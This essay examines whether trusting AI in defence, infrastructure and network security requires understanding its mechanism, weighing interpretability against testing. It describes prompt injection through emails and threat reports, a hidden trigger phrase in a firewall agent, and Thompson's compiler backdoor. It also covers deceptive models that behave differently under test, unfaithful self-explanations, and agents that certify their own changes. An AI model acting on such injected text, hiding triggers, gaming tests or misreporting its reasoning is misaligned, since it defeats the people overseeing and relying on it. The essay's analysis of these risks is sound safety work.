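# Understanding an AI system as a condition for trusting it in security-sensitive settings

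## What trust, understanding and verification mean here

Armed forces, utilities and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) in defence, in power grids and other critical infrastructure, and in computer network security, where somebody may try to turn it against them. Many researchers and public agencies hold that nobody should trust an AI system in these settings without understanding what it does and how it works. Others in the field reject that condition or think it is impossible to meet.

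The dispute is partly about evidence and partly about words. Rudner and Toner (2021) complained in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that people in the field use "trustworthiness", "reliability", "transparency" and "verifiability" loosely and often interchangeably. They said this makes it hard to measure progress or report results to the public.

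### Trust and trustworthiness

In a common basic definition from sociology, A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's best interest and accepts being vulnerable to what B does. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) adapts this definition to machines. It ties trust to a "contract", meaning whatever the person expects of the system, such as correct answers or equal treatment of two groups, and insists that any discussion of trust in an AI system make the contract explicit. It also distinguishes trust, which is a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. A system is trustworthy for a given contract if it is capable of keeping that contract. People can therefore trust a system that is not trustworthy, or fail to trust one that is.

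Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, they propose measuring people's trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring their trust again. Suppose a doctor trusts a diagnostic program because its screens look professional. Making the program's predictions worse would not change the doctor's trust, so that trust is unwarranted, even if the program is excellent. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) instead defines justified trust by the person's behaviour, which must suit the system's actual trustworthiness. People tend to misuse a system when they trust it more than it deserves and to leave it unused when they trust it too little.

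For an organisation defending a network, it is useful to define trust as relying on a system without checking each result. That trust is justified when there is good evidence that the system will do what people rely on it to do. This is stricter than the review's definition, because an operator who relies on a good system by luck behaves suitably but has no justification. Trust in this sense does not depend on feeling confident. Lipton observes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a person may feel more at ease with a model they understand even if the understanding serves no obvious purpose.

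### Security-sensitive settings

A setting is security-sensitive if an adversary may choose the inputs and a failure is costly or hard to undo. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2025) with the National Security Agency and two research bodies of the Department of Defense. The paper lists military guidance, satellites, factory control, transport and energy production as examples of systems that depend on software in such settings. The agencies want this software to work in normal, abnormal and hostile conditions.

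Two of their cases show how abnormal conditions differ from hostile ones. In 2007 an on-board computer crashed when twelve F-22 fighters flying from Hawaii to Japan crossed the International Date Line. The crash, which nobody had intended, disabled navigation, fuel and communication systems. In 2022, around the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers erased the embedded software of thousands of satellite modems, which hampered the Ukrainian military and caused 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe to malfunction. Once engineers have fixed the F-22 fault, the planes can cross the date line because it stays in the same place, but attackers will look for another route when defenders close one.

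Average performance is therefore a poor guide to the worst case. A tester usually draws inputs from some distribution *D*, such as last month's network traffic, and counts the failures to estimate the probability that the system fails on an input from *D*. If that probability is one in 10,000, the system scores 99.99 per cent. An attacker instead searches for a single input on which the system fails and sends it as often as needed, so the failure rate on the attacker's inputs may be close to 100 per cent. According to Jacovi and colleagues, a test supports trust only to the extent that the test cases resemble the cases the system will meet later. An attacker can prevent that resemblance by choosing inputs unlike those in the test.

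Lipton describes image classifiers that did well on fresh test images but misclassified images that researchers had altered too slightly for a human eye to notice. He also gives the example of a person who wants a better credit score and asks for higher credit limits while spending the same as before, which improves the debt ratio that the scoring model uses. Dykstra (2026) points out in *Accountable partial understanding* that defenders are uncertain about the whole system, while an attacker needs to resolve the uncertainty about only one path through it.

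### Why learned models are opaque even to their makers

Programmers write ordinary software as instructions. Rudner and Toner give the example of a simplified autopilot that lifts the nose if it drops and rolls a little right if the plane banks left. A person can later see which condition triggered which response. A linear model, a simple kind of machine learning, is nearly as easy to read. To predict a salary from age and years of schooling, it multiplies each by a number, called a parameter, that a computer has fitted to past data. Anyone can look at both parameters.

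A large language model (the system behind a chatbot such as Claude) has billions of parameters, which do not correspond one-to-one with anything that has a name. Its developers choose the architecture, the data and the training method. Training then adjusts the parameters, and the model's strategies for answering questions form in the process without anybody writing them down. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, who heads Anthropic, quotes his colleague Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built". Anthropic, which makes Claude, admits in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that its developers do not understand how models do most of the things they do.

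Rudner and Toner think the common name "black box" is not quite right for such a model, since researchers know the arithmetic and can read every parameter. But researchers cannot connect the numbers to the concepts they care about, so they cannot explain, for example, why the model mistook a cat for a dog. Part of the difficulty is superposition, which means that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons (the basic units of the network). Most neurons therefore respond to a mix of unrelated words and ideas, and looking at them one at a time reveals little.

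Ordinary software is also hard to understand. Dykstra notes that large systems have long been more than any one person can comprehend, and CISA and its co-authors complain that manufacturers build software much faster than they learn to understand it. Still, an engineer with a conventional program's source code can in principle trace a fault to a line that somebody wrote, whereas a language model has no such line.

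### Agents, and a firewall example

A language model on its own produces text, and an AI agent is a language model set up so that it can also take actions. In May 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued joint guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They describe an agent as a language model together with external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. The people who set up an agent give it goals, such as minimising a server's downtime; triggers, which are the conditions on which it acts; and privileges, which determine what it may read or change. Some agents can create further agents for parts of a task.

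An agent's trace is the ordered record of its inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and results. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts.

Each of these components gives an attacker another way into the system. In the agencies' example, an attacker puts instructions into a phishing email, and an agent that monitors email treats them as a request and downloads malware. This is called prompt injection, and it can also come through a web page or a database entry. In their guidance, the agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but they also observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

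Dykstra, a security researcher, describes a riskier kind of agent, and a version of it helps distinguish the concepts in this field. Suppose a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's network, runs an agent that reads alerts from the team's own sensors and threat reports from outside. The agent is also allowed to change the rules of the firewall, which allows or blocks connections. One night an alert shows an internal server exchanging data with an unfamiliar address, which an outside report attributes to a criminal group. The agent adds a rule blocking the address while the operator on duty is still reading the alert.

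The agent may have stopped an intrusion, but outsiders write the reports it acts on, and the intruder may be one of them. An attacker could plant an address in a report to make the agent cut off a legitimate service, or to keep the staff busy while the real attack takes a different path. Dykstra warns that the people who investigate afterwards may see only that a rule changed, with no record of why or on what evidence.

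### Understanding, explanation and verification

Official definitions of understanding are broad. CISA and its co-authors define "software understanding" as the practice of constructing and assessing software so as to verify its functionality, safety and security in all conditions, and they include AI systems. NASA's *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2026), a short article on their paper, describes it as a rigorous ability to characterise how software behaves. Neither definition separates what a system does from what goes on inside it, and the agencies' version makes verification part of understanding. Separating all three is useful for AI systems because an organisation can have one without the others.

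Understanding a system's behaviour means knowing what it does over a stated range of inputs and conditions. For the firewall agent, this means knowing which rules it adds, removes or leaves alone over a stated range of alerts and reports, including forged ones.

Understanding a system's mechanism means knowing which internal processes produce its behaviour, well enough to predict the effect of changing them. Anthropic's researchers did this on a small scale when they asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found internal activity that represented Texas and replaced it with the activity for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. An engineer who understood the firewall agent's mechanism would know, for instance, that an internal signal for "reputable source" drives its decisions to block, and could correctly predict what the agent would do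 after turning that signal down.

Transparency is access to information about a system's design, training, internals, tests or actions. It makes understanding possible but does not guarantee it. Someone who downloads a model's published parameters can inspect every one of them but may have no idea what they do.

Interpretability is research that seeks to understand a model's mechanism from its internal values. The word has also been used more broadly and vaguely. Lipton examined that use in an article on classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, and found that people who asked for interpretability wanted different things from it. Some wanted a reason to trust the model, while others hoped for clues about causes in the world, wanted information that would help a human decide, or were worried about fairness. Others feared that a model would fail once conditions changed. As an example,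 Lipton cites a medical model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die, presumably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If doctors had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients might have lost the treatment that kept them alive.

Interpretability methods vary as much as their aims. Lipton uses "transparency" in a narrower sense than access to the model. It may mean that a person could step through the model's whole calculation in reasonable time, that each part of the model has a plain meaning, or that mathematicians can prove how its training will turn out. A model can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, every branch of a large decision tree may make sense even though nobody can hold the whole tree in mind. Post hoc explanations leave the model unchanged and supply a sentence, a highlighted image or a similar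 past case. Lipton concludes that a claim of interpretability means little until its author defines the term, and he warns that developers who tune explanations to please people may produce plausible but misleading ones.

An explanation is an account of why a system produced a particular output or action. It is faithful if it gives the actual causes. Claude's explanation of its own arithmetic can be unfaithful. When Anthropic's researchers traced how the model adds 36 and 59, they found two parallel computations, one that approximates the sum and one that works out the last digit. When asked for its method, the model instead describes the one taught in schools, carrying the 1. (The researchers caution that their tools capture only a fraction of the computation and may introduce artefacts.) A faithful explanation of the night's rule change would give the actual cause of the agent's decision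 to block that address, which was perhaps the outside report, even though the agent's own note mentions unusual traffic.

Verification means showing that a system, output or action meets a stated requirement, either by proof or by a check that does not rely on the system's own report. A specification is an exact statement of that requirement. Dykstra imagines somebody instructing such an agent to "contain suspicious hosts", which is not yet a specification because it leaves open which machines count as suspicious. "No rule may block the payroll server from reaching the bank" is much closer to one. Verifying the night's rule change would mean running the new set of rules through a separate tool to confirm that the payroll server can still reach the bank.

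The result of that check would not depend on the agent's reasons. Even a perfectly faithful explanation might show that the agent had good reasons for a rule that breaks the requirement. Dykstra is particularly wary of agents that make a change, write the tests for it and then certify the result, which he regards as a polished form of self-attestation. Assurance is the broader term for the organised evidence and argument that someone offers for relying on a system in a given use. It can combine tests, inspection, explanations and proofs.

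### Three positions

Jacovi and colleagues trace warranted trust in a model to two sources, which they illustrate by comparing the model to a doctor. Patients may trust a doctor who backs up a diagnosis with respectable studies, because they already accept that kind of reasoning. They may also trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses, whatever the reasoning. Of the three positions on AI in security-sensitive settings, one bases trust on the first source, another bases it on the second, and the third starts from doubt that either will be sufficient.

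- Trust requires knowing how the system works, since an adversary can always try something that the testers did not.
- Tested behaviour is enough, provided that the tests are demanding and close to the conditions of use, because the harm or benefit comes from what a system does and not from how it does it.
- Limits and accountability should decide, because understanding will always be partial (this is Dykstra's view), and so what matters is how much the system may do, whether people can reverse it and who answers for the result.

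## The view that trust requires knowing how the system works

People who hold this view usually start from the limits of testing. Set out in full, their argument has four premises:

1. Tests sample a system's behaviour, so they show what it did on some inputs and leave the rest open.
2. In a security-sensitive setting, an adversary or a rare condition selects inputs that the testers did not sample.
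3. Only knowledge of the mechanism supports conclusions about those inputs.
4. People can obtain that knowledge.

The conclusion is that nobody should trust an AI system in such a setting without understanding its mechanism.

### Which premises are matters of logic and which of fact

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 different inputs of just ten tokens, and a threat report for the firewall agent could easily be a thousand tokens long. Tests can therefore only sample a system's behaviour, unless it has so few possible inputs that somebody can try them all.

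The premise about selection follows partly from the definition of a security-sensitive setting. But it also depends on the empirical claims that the system fails on some untested input and that attackers can find that input. Amodei thinks both are true of chatbots. He writes that there are a great many ways to trick a model into giving out what its developers have tried to block, and that the only way to discover one of these "jailbreaks" is by trial.

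This view depends mainly on the claim that only knowledge of the mechanism can justify trust. Suppose there are two versions of the firewall agent. One blocks an address when the evidence supports it. The other does the same but also blocks any address in a report containing a certain odd phrase. If no test report contains the phrase, the two versions give identical test results, so the engineers cannot tell from those results which version they have. An engineer who could trace what leads to a decision to block might find the phrase among the causes.

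So, as a matter of logic, we can never tell from test results alone what a system will do on untested inputs. It does not follow that we could tell only by knowing the mechanism, or that engineers can know the mechanism well enough to find the phrase, since both of these are empirical claims.

The premise that people can obtain this knowledge is wholly empirical, and the other three premises already imply that trust requires understanding without it. If people cannot understand AI systems, the requirement still stands, and they should not trust the systems in these settings at all. Doubting that researchers will ever understand large models is therefore a reason to keep the models out of power grids rather than to drop the requirement.

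A weaker claim is that understanding the mechanism is valuable evidence, to be weighed with tests and other safeguards. This claim needs much less support, because it holds if knowledge of the mechanism sometimes reveals a failure that tests missed. The strong claim, that understanding is necessary, holds only if tests and other safeguards cannot justify trust on their own. Several prominent advocates use the language of the strong claim but make proposals that fit the weak one.

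### Opacity as a source of risk

In an April 2025 essay, Amodei attributes many of the risks of generative AI to its opacity. He argues that because developers cannot see how these systems work, they cannot predict unintended harmful behaviour and so struggle to rule it out. He adds that organisations keep the systems out of many safety-critical and financial uses because nobody can fully set limits on their errors. If developers could see inside the systems, he suggests, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically instead of one at a time.

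Amodei's argument applies most strongly to deception. If developers worry that a model might deceive them, good behaviour in a test is poor evidence, because a deceptive model would also behave well there. The system itself is then the adversary, and it decides when the failure occurs. Amodei compares such testing to finding out whether people are terrorists by asking them. The answers may be of some use, but nobody would rely on them.

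He therefore wants inspection of a model's internals to work like a hidden exam, as an independent check on what training has produced. To keep the check independent, developers must not train a model on what the inspection finds, since training would then favour models that pass whether or not they are sound. Even consulting the inspection too often while adjusting the training would gradually make it less independent.

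Amodei comes close to the strong claim when he writes that, for future systems central to the economy and national security, it is "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". But ruling out total ignorance requires much less than full understanding, and he says the matter is not all-or-nothing. For now, he opposes a law that would require inspections, because nobody could yet say what it should make companies do. His company, which hopes to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, already sells models that its developers mostly do not understand.

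In 2026, TechRadar reported, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL warned that AI tools are advancing fast enough to outpace people's understanding of how they work, while the systems' understanding of human behaviour keeps growing. AI systems now also design and refine other AI systems. Horvitz and West do not demand that people understand every line of code, but their warning suggests that knowledge of how these systems work may become impossible to obtain later, even if people can obtain it now.

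The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 makes a practical version of the argument. It says that specialists often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, which makes the model hard to predict and therefore hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The plan recommends research on interpretability, on controlling AI systems and on making them robust against attack. This is the weak form of the argument, because the plan treats better understanding as a way to use AI more widely in national security, not as a condition of use.

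### The Pentagon's transparency clause

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers of autonomous weapons to use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". How far they must go depends on what could happen if the weapon attacked the wrong target or an outsider interfered with it. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, noted that this clause was not in the original directive of 2012, the year in which he says the deep learning revolution began. Deep neural networks often have problems with transparency and explainability.

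The clause is one of several safeguards, and confidence in a weapon is supposed to come instead from verification, realistic testing, training and doctrine. Together these must show that the weapon works as expected even against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The Department of Defense thus accepts that adversaries will look for untested weaknesses, but it responds mostly with harder tests. One of the department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, calls for "appropriate understanding" of the technology and of how people develop and operate it. An officer could have that understanding without knowing which internal process makes a model classify a truck as a tank. The directive also excludes cyberspace capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system, so it would not cover the firewall agent.

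The wording may not last. President Trump called for an update to the directive in June 2026, and officials were still revising it that September, according to a Washington Post report published in Romanian as Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*. At UN talks in Geneva the same month, the United States and Russia secured the removal of a draft agreement's requirement that autonomous weapons work predictably and safely.

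Pentagon officials do not always follow the department's guidelines on responsible AI, which are set out in a memo and are not binding. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials who were building AI weapons and tools. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidelines, but four said their project's requirements did not match them. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage.

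### Building models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people should use models that are interpretable from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones after the fact. She calls a model interpretable when its designers have restricted its form so that people can follow what it computes.

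Rudin objects that explanations cannot be completely faithful to the model they explain. A typical explanation method builds a simpler model that imitates the opaque one. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. If it matches the original's predictions 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the user does not know which tenth. Even an imitation that nearly always matches may rely on different variables. Her example is a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Because both correlate with race in the data, an imitation based on race could match the predictions quite well and mislead people into believing that the original uses race.

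Other explanations give too little detail to be informative. In one of her examples, highlighting on a photograph shows which parts mattered when a network identified a Siberian husky. Highlighting the evidence that the animal is a flute produces essentially the same image.

The alternative can be very short. COMPAS, a commercial product that US courts use in parole and bail decisions, calculates the risk of rearrest from more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a model of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

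- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- anyone with more than three.

On data from Broward County in Florida, the two had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. No expert wrote the three rules. A program searched for the list of rules that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules),

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if that removes at least one percentage point of error. The search is hard in principle, but the program took less than a minute to find the best possible list for these data. Long models also give people more chances to slip. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain an error.

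Rudin thinks accurate interpretable models exist because of what she calls the Rashomon set, which is all the models that predict about equally well on a given set of data. Because data are finite, this set is often large and varied, so it probably includes a simple model. Rudin presents this as a theory, but it fits her experience. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data, and the real gains came from reading the results and correcting the data. She proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs as well.

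This is the best available support for the premise that people can obtain the knowledge, but it covers only some systems. Rudin is most confident about structured data, such as tables in which every column has a meaning. For images, she cites networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical heads or feathers from the training images, and these are about as accurate as ordinary networks. Free text is harder. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) points out that a linear model with five to ten features is unsuitable for it. The machine-learning researcher Bryon Aragam is more optimistic. He told the business school magazine Chicago Booth that designers can build interpretability into even the largest neural network from the beginning. For the firewall agent, a short list of rules might decide which addresses to block, but another component would still have to read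 the threat reports.

If people can understand how a model works, attackers can too. Rudin replies that people can game a model only if it was badly designed. In a well-designed credit model, for example, anything that improves a person's score should also make them more creditworthy. This reply works where designers can reward the behaviour they want, but it is much less convincing for an intrusion detector, because an intruder who knows the rules can avoid triggering them and remain just as dangerous.

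### The wolves and the snow

Rudin distrusts explanations of opaque models, but a well-known experiment suggests that even an imperfect explanation can expose a bad model. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which all of the wolves and none of the huskies stood in snow. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of what the animal looked like.

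The researchers picked the photographs by hand and trained the bad classifier intentionally, to see whether people would notice, though some retellings present this as an embarrassing accident. They showed its answers on ten photographs to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The classifier got eight right and mislabeled a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students then saw the same photographs with explanations that highlighted the parts of each image that led to the answer.

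| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cause | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The result supports the weak claim but gives less support to the strong one, because nearly half the students had suspected from the answers alone that the classifier relied on snow, and a tester who thought to photograph more huskies in winter would have caught the fault. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change. The method, called LIME, varies the input, observes how the output changes and fits a simple model to the results. The students therefore learned about the mechanism through more observation of behaviour, not through inspection of the classifier's internals.

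Another experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* is less famous but closer to practice, because nobody planted the fault. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, using a standard collection in which names and message headers often reveal the topic. It scored 94.0 per cent on test posts from that collection but 57.3 per cent on web pages from elsewhere, where guessing would score 50. After they removed many of the misleading words, a new version scored 88.6 per cent on the test posts and 69.0 per cent on the web pages. Anyone choosing by test score would have chosen the worse classifier. People with no training in machine learning mostly chose the better one when they saw which words each relied on. However, the researchers knew which was better only because they had also tested both on the web pages.

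### A back door that no source code shows

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how both testing a program and reading its code can miss a fault. His example involves a compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into the machine code a computer runs.

An attacker first alters the compiler so that whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would see this alteration, so the attacker adds another that makes the compiler insert both whenever it translates a compiler, including a new version of itself. The attacker translates the altered source code once, then deletes the alterations from it. The source code of both programs is now clean, but every compiler that people build with the altered one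 still contains both alterations.

Ordinary tests would almost certainly miss a back door that opens with a secret password. If the password has eight characters from a set of 95, there are about 6.6 × 10^15 possibilities. Trying them all at a million a second would take about 210 years, while the attacker, who knows the password, needs one attempt. Reading the source code fails too, and Thompson concluded that people cannot fully trust code that they did not entirely create themselves. Understanding a system protects them only if it extends to what the machine actually runs, which for an AI model means the parameters. A back door planted through the training data might not appear anywhere in the training code, even if the company published all of it.

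The lecture also raises a problem for the strong claim. Someone who has inspected the compiler still relies on the program that loads it and the processor that runs it. If people may trust only what they understand, they may not trust any computer, including one that runs Rudin's three rules. Supporters can answer that somebody, not everybody, has to understand each part, and that engineers understand processors. Nobody understands a large language model in that way. But if the engineers' understanding is enough, ordinary users are trusting the engineers and need some reason to do so, such as a good record.

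### What would refute the two disputed premises

The claim that only knowledge of the mechanism can support conclusions about untested inputs would be false if some other method reliably did so. Security engineers already have such methods for some purposes, including one that David A. Wheeler worked out for Thompson's attack. A defender compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the resulting program to compile the same source code again, and compares the output bit for bit with the suspect compiler. If they match, and the second compiler does not carry the same back door, everything in the suspect compiler comes from its source code. The defender still has to read that source code but does not need to understand how the second compiler works.

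The separate tool that checks whether the payroll server can still reach the bank is another counterexample. It checks every rule the firewall agent might propose, including rules that result from forgeries nobody thought to test. The premise is therefore false as a universal statement. Its defenders can limit it to requirements that nobody can write a specification for, such as blocking only real threats, since no separate tool can check those.

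An experiment could test this narrower version. Researchers would plant faults with rare triggers in several models. One group of investigators could only query the models, while another could also inspect their internals. Both would predict what the models do on inputs chosen by a third party. If the groups predicted equally well over many trials, the premise would be much less convincing. Amodei describes a smaller exercise of this type, in which several teams found a planted flaw and some used interpretability tools productively.

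The premise that people can learn how a system works is hard to refute unless somebody attaches a date to it, as Amodei does. Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to detect most problems in a model reliably by 2027, and he would bet strongly on a sophisticated and reliable method of diagnosis within five to ten years of his essay. At the time, Anthropic's researchers had identified more than 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion, in which case the concepts identified would be about 3 per cent of the total. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the campaigning website If Anyone Builds It, describes interpretability as still in its infancy.

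Missing those dates would count against the forecasts more than against the premise. The premise would be in more trouble if understanding fell further behind with each generation of models, as Horvitz and West fear, or if every explanation short enough for a person to follow left out the rare cases that an attacker would use. Rudin's version is easier to test, because researchers can try to build an interpretable model for a particular task and see how much accuracy they lose. She has also proposed a milder alternative to her ban, requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. If Rudin is right, most of those reports would show little or no difference in accuracy.

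## The view that tested behaviour is enough

Supporters of this view point out that people already rely on many devices they do not understand, because those devices have a good record. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, gives the example of patients with a new pacemaker, who check their own pulse at first and gradually come to trust the device.

### The argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known version of this argument in 2019. According to *Putting explainable AI in context*, he holds that accuracy makes explanations of AI systems less necessary or even unnecessary. He observes that doctors' own decisions are often opaque and that their knowledge of causes is fragmentary. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood.

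London also warns that patients suffer when people value an explanation of how a treatment works above careful tests of whether it works. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this plausible theory was false.

Critics reply that machine learning detects only correlations, so a system that nobody can interpret is dangerous and may make patients lose trust in their doctors. The model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk seems to support them. But a defender of testing can answer that the model's predictions were right for the care hospitals gave at the time, and that nobody had tested it on deciding who needed care.

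The comparison with medicine is weaker for security, because attackers can study how a system was tested and look for cases where it fails, which diseases cannot do. Bacteria come closest because they evolve resistance, which is why doctors cannot rely indefinitely on an antibiotic's old trial results.

### Shen's ladder

Shen, a machine-learning researcher at the biotechnology company Genentech, makes the boldest claim for testing. He ranks the levels of access people can have to a model.

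| Level | Access | What the person can find out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not know that the model exists | Nothing |
| 1 | Knows of the model but has limited ability to run it | What its inputs and outputs look like |
| 2 | Can run it at will but cannot see inside | How it performs on any task and data |
| 3 | Can run it at will and understand its internals | What it has learned and how it decides |

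Shen claims in his title that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that being able to run the model at will (level 2) is both.

His argument for sufficiency starts from the idea of a trust contract, which he takes from Jacovi and colleagues. A contract specifies the data that the model will meet, the tasks on which to measure it and what counts as success. For the firewall agent, success might mean that fewer than one block in a thousand is wrongful. To evaluate trust is then to estimate

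P(the model keeps the contract | the evidence about its behaviour).

Someone who can run the model on any task and any data can collect this evidence about its behaviour. Level 2 allows this without any view of the internals, so it is sufficient, and interpretability is not necessary.

However, an engineer with level 2 access, who can run the model on any input, might still never try the odd phrase that sets off one version of the firewall agent. Shen acknowledges that level 2 may require enormous effort in practice. He also distinguishes estimation, in which testers have plenty of samples of the data named in the contract, from inference, in which they must reason from tests on other data. A defender has no samples of next year's attacks, so has to rely on inference. Shen has shown that interpretability is not logically required, but he has not shown that tests will produce enough evidence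 about a particular system.

He also treats a model as a function that always gives the same output for the same input. An agent fits this description only if the input includes its memory and the state of every tool and web page it consults, and testers cannot reproduce all of that at will.

The other half of the claim is that interpretability is insufficient and running the model is necessary. Shen quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned users of a program that he had "only proved it correct, not tried it". Engineers can trust a short program after reading it, but for a long one they also insist on tests. This argument is persuasive for large models. But Shen claims less in his text than in his title. He limits the claim to "many real problems" and accepts that internal knowledge can be enough when the model and the contract are simple. For example, anyone can see what Rudin's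 three rules will predict for a man of 19 without running them. Shen adds that nobody can settle certain questions about some programs without running them. But the results behind this point concern programs in general, and a particular model may be much easier to analyse.

Shen accepts that interpretability is useful for finding failures. For example, researchers found that one image classifier recognised chocolate sauce by the presence of spoons, so even before collecting photographs of sauce without a spoon, they could predict that it would misclassify them. He thinks knowledge of a model's internals is much weaker evidence that the model will succeed. This is a large concession for a security team, because much of its work is finding failures before an attacker does.

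### Computational reliabilism

Philosophers have tried to say when a good track record justifies a belief. In Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Durán and Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019) and called it computational reliabilism. Durán and Jongsma extended it to medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021).

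Durán and Jongsma imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if the program is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. A reliable program is more likely to give trustworthy results in future than an unreliable one that has been right so far by luck. Staff therefore need grounds for thinking that the program's good record was not luck. These grounds, known in the theory as reliability indicators, include checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether the results hold when the model is changed, the past success of similar methods, and expert judgement.

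Durán and Jongsma also use this argument against transparency. If a second program displays the variables that determined the dose, the staff have to trust its display even though that program is opaque too. The objection works against explanations added to an opaque model, but not against a model that people can read directly.

Durán (2025) argues in *Beyond transparency* that high accuracy alone does not justify believing an AI system's output. He discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals. Given one photograph from each group, it would pick out the supposed criminal about 95 per cent of the time (a score of 0.954 on a standard measure). When the researchers assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that the original result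 was not due to overfitting. Durán still argues that no one is justified in believing the network's verdicts, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions that facial measurements leave out. His version of reliabilism therefore requires an understanding of the subject the system is judging, but not of how the system works.

Durán adds that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. He says that IBM's Watson for Oncology was successful in the United States, but that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched local doctors' best diagnosis. Similarly, a firewall agent's good record at a bank may not carry over to a power station, where normal traffic is different.

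Durán and Jongsma make concessions that weaken the case for relying on tests alone. They call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that computational reliabilism does not require it. They also say that a justified belief is not enough to justify acting on it. Even when an algorithm reliably warns that a premature baby is at risk of a serious infection, doctors can reasonably disagree about whether to give antibiotics at once or wait for symptoms, because the drugs have side effects. Similarly, the firewall agent may be right that an address is probably hostile, but blocking it could still do more harm than the intrusion.

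*Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* applies reliabilism to the assessment itself. On this account, confidence in a system is justified only if it comes from a method whose results tend to match the system's actual trustworthiness. Tests do not meet this condition if models behave differently when they detect a test, and there is some evidence that they do.

### Are people held to the same standard?

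Organisations rely on human experts whose brains nobody can inspect. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) suspect that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. A loan officer can give reasons for refusing an applicant, but may have made them up afterwards to justify a first impression. Young (2022) reported that Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues think people ask more of algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand human decisions. London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals also routinely overestimate their own skill at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue statistical methods.

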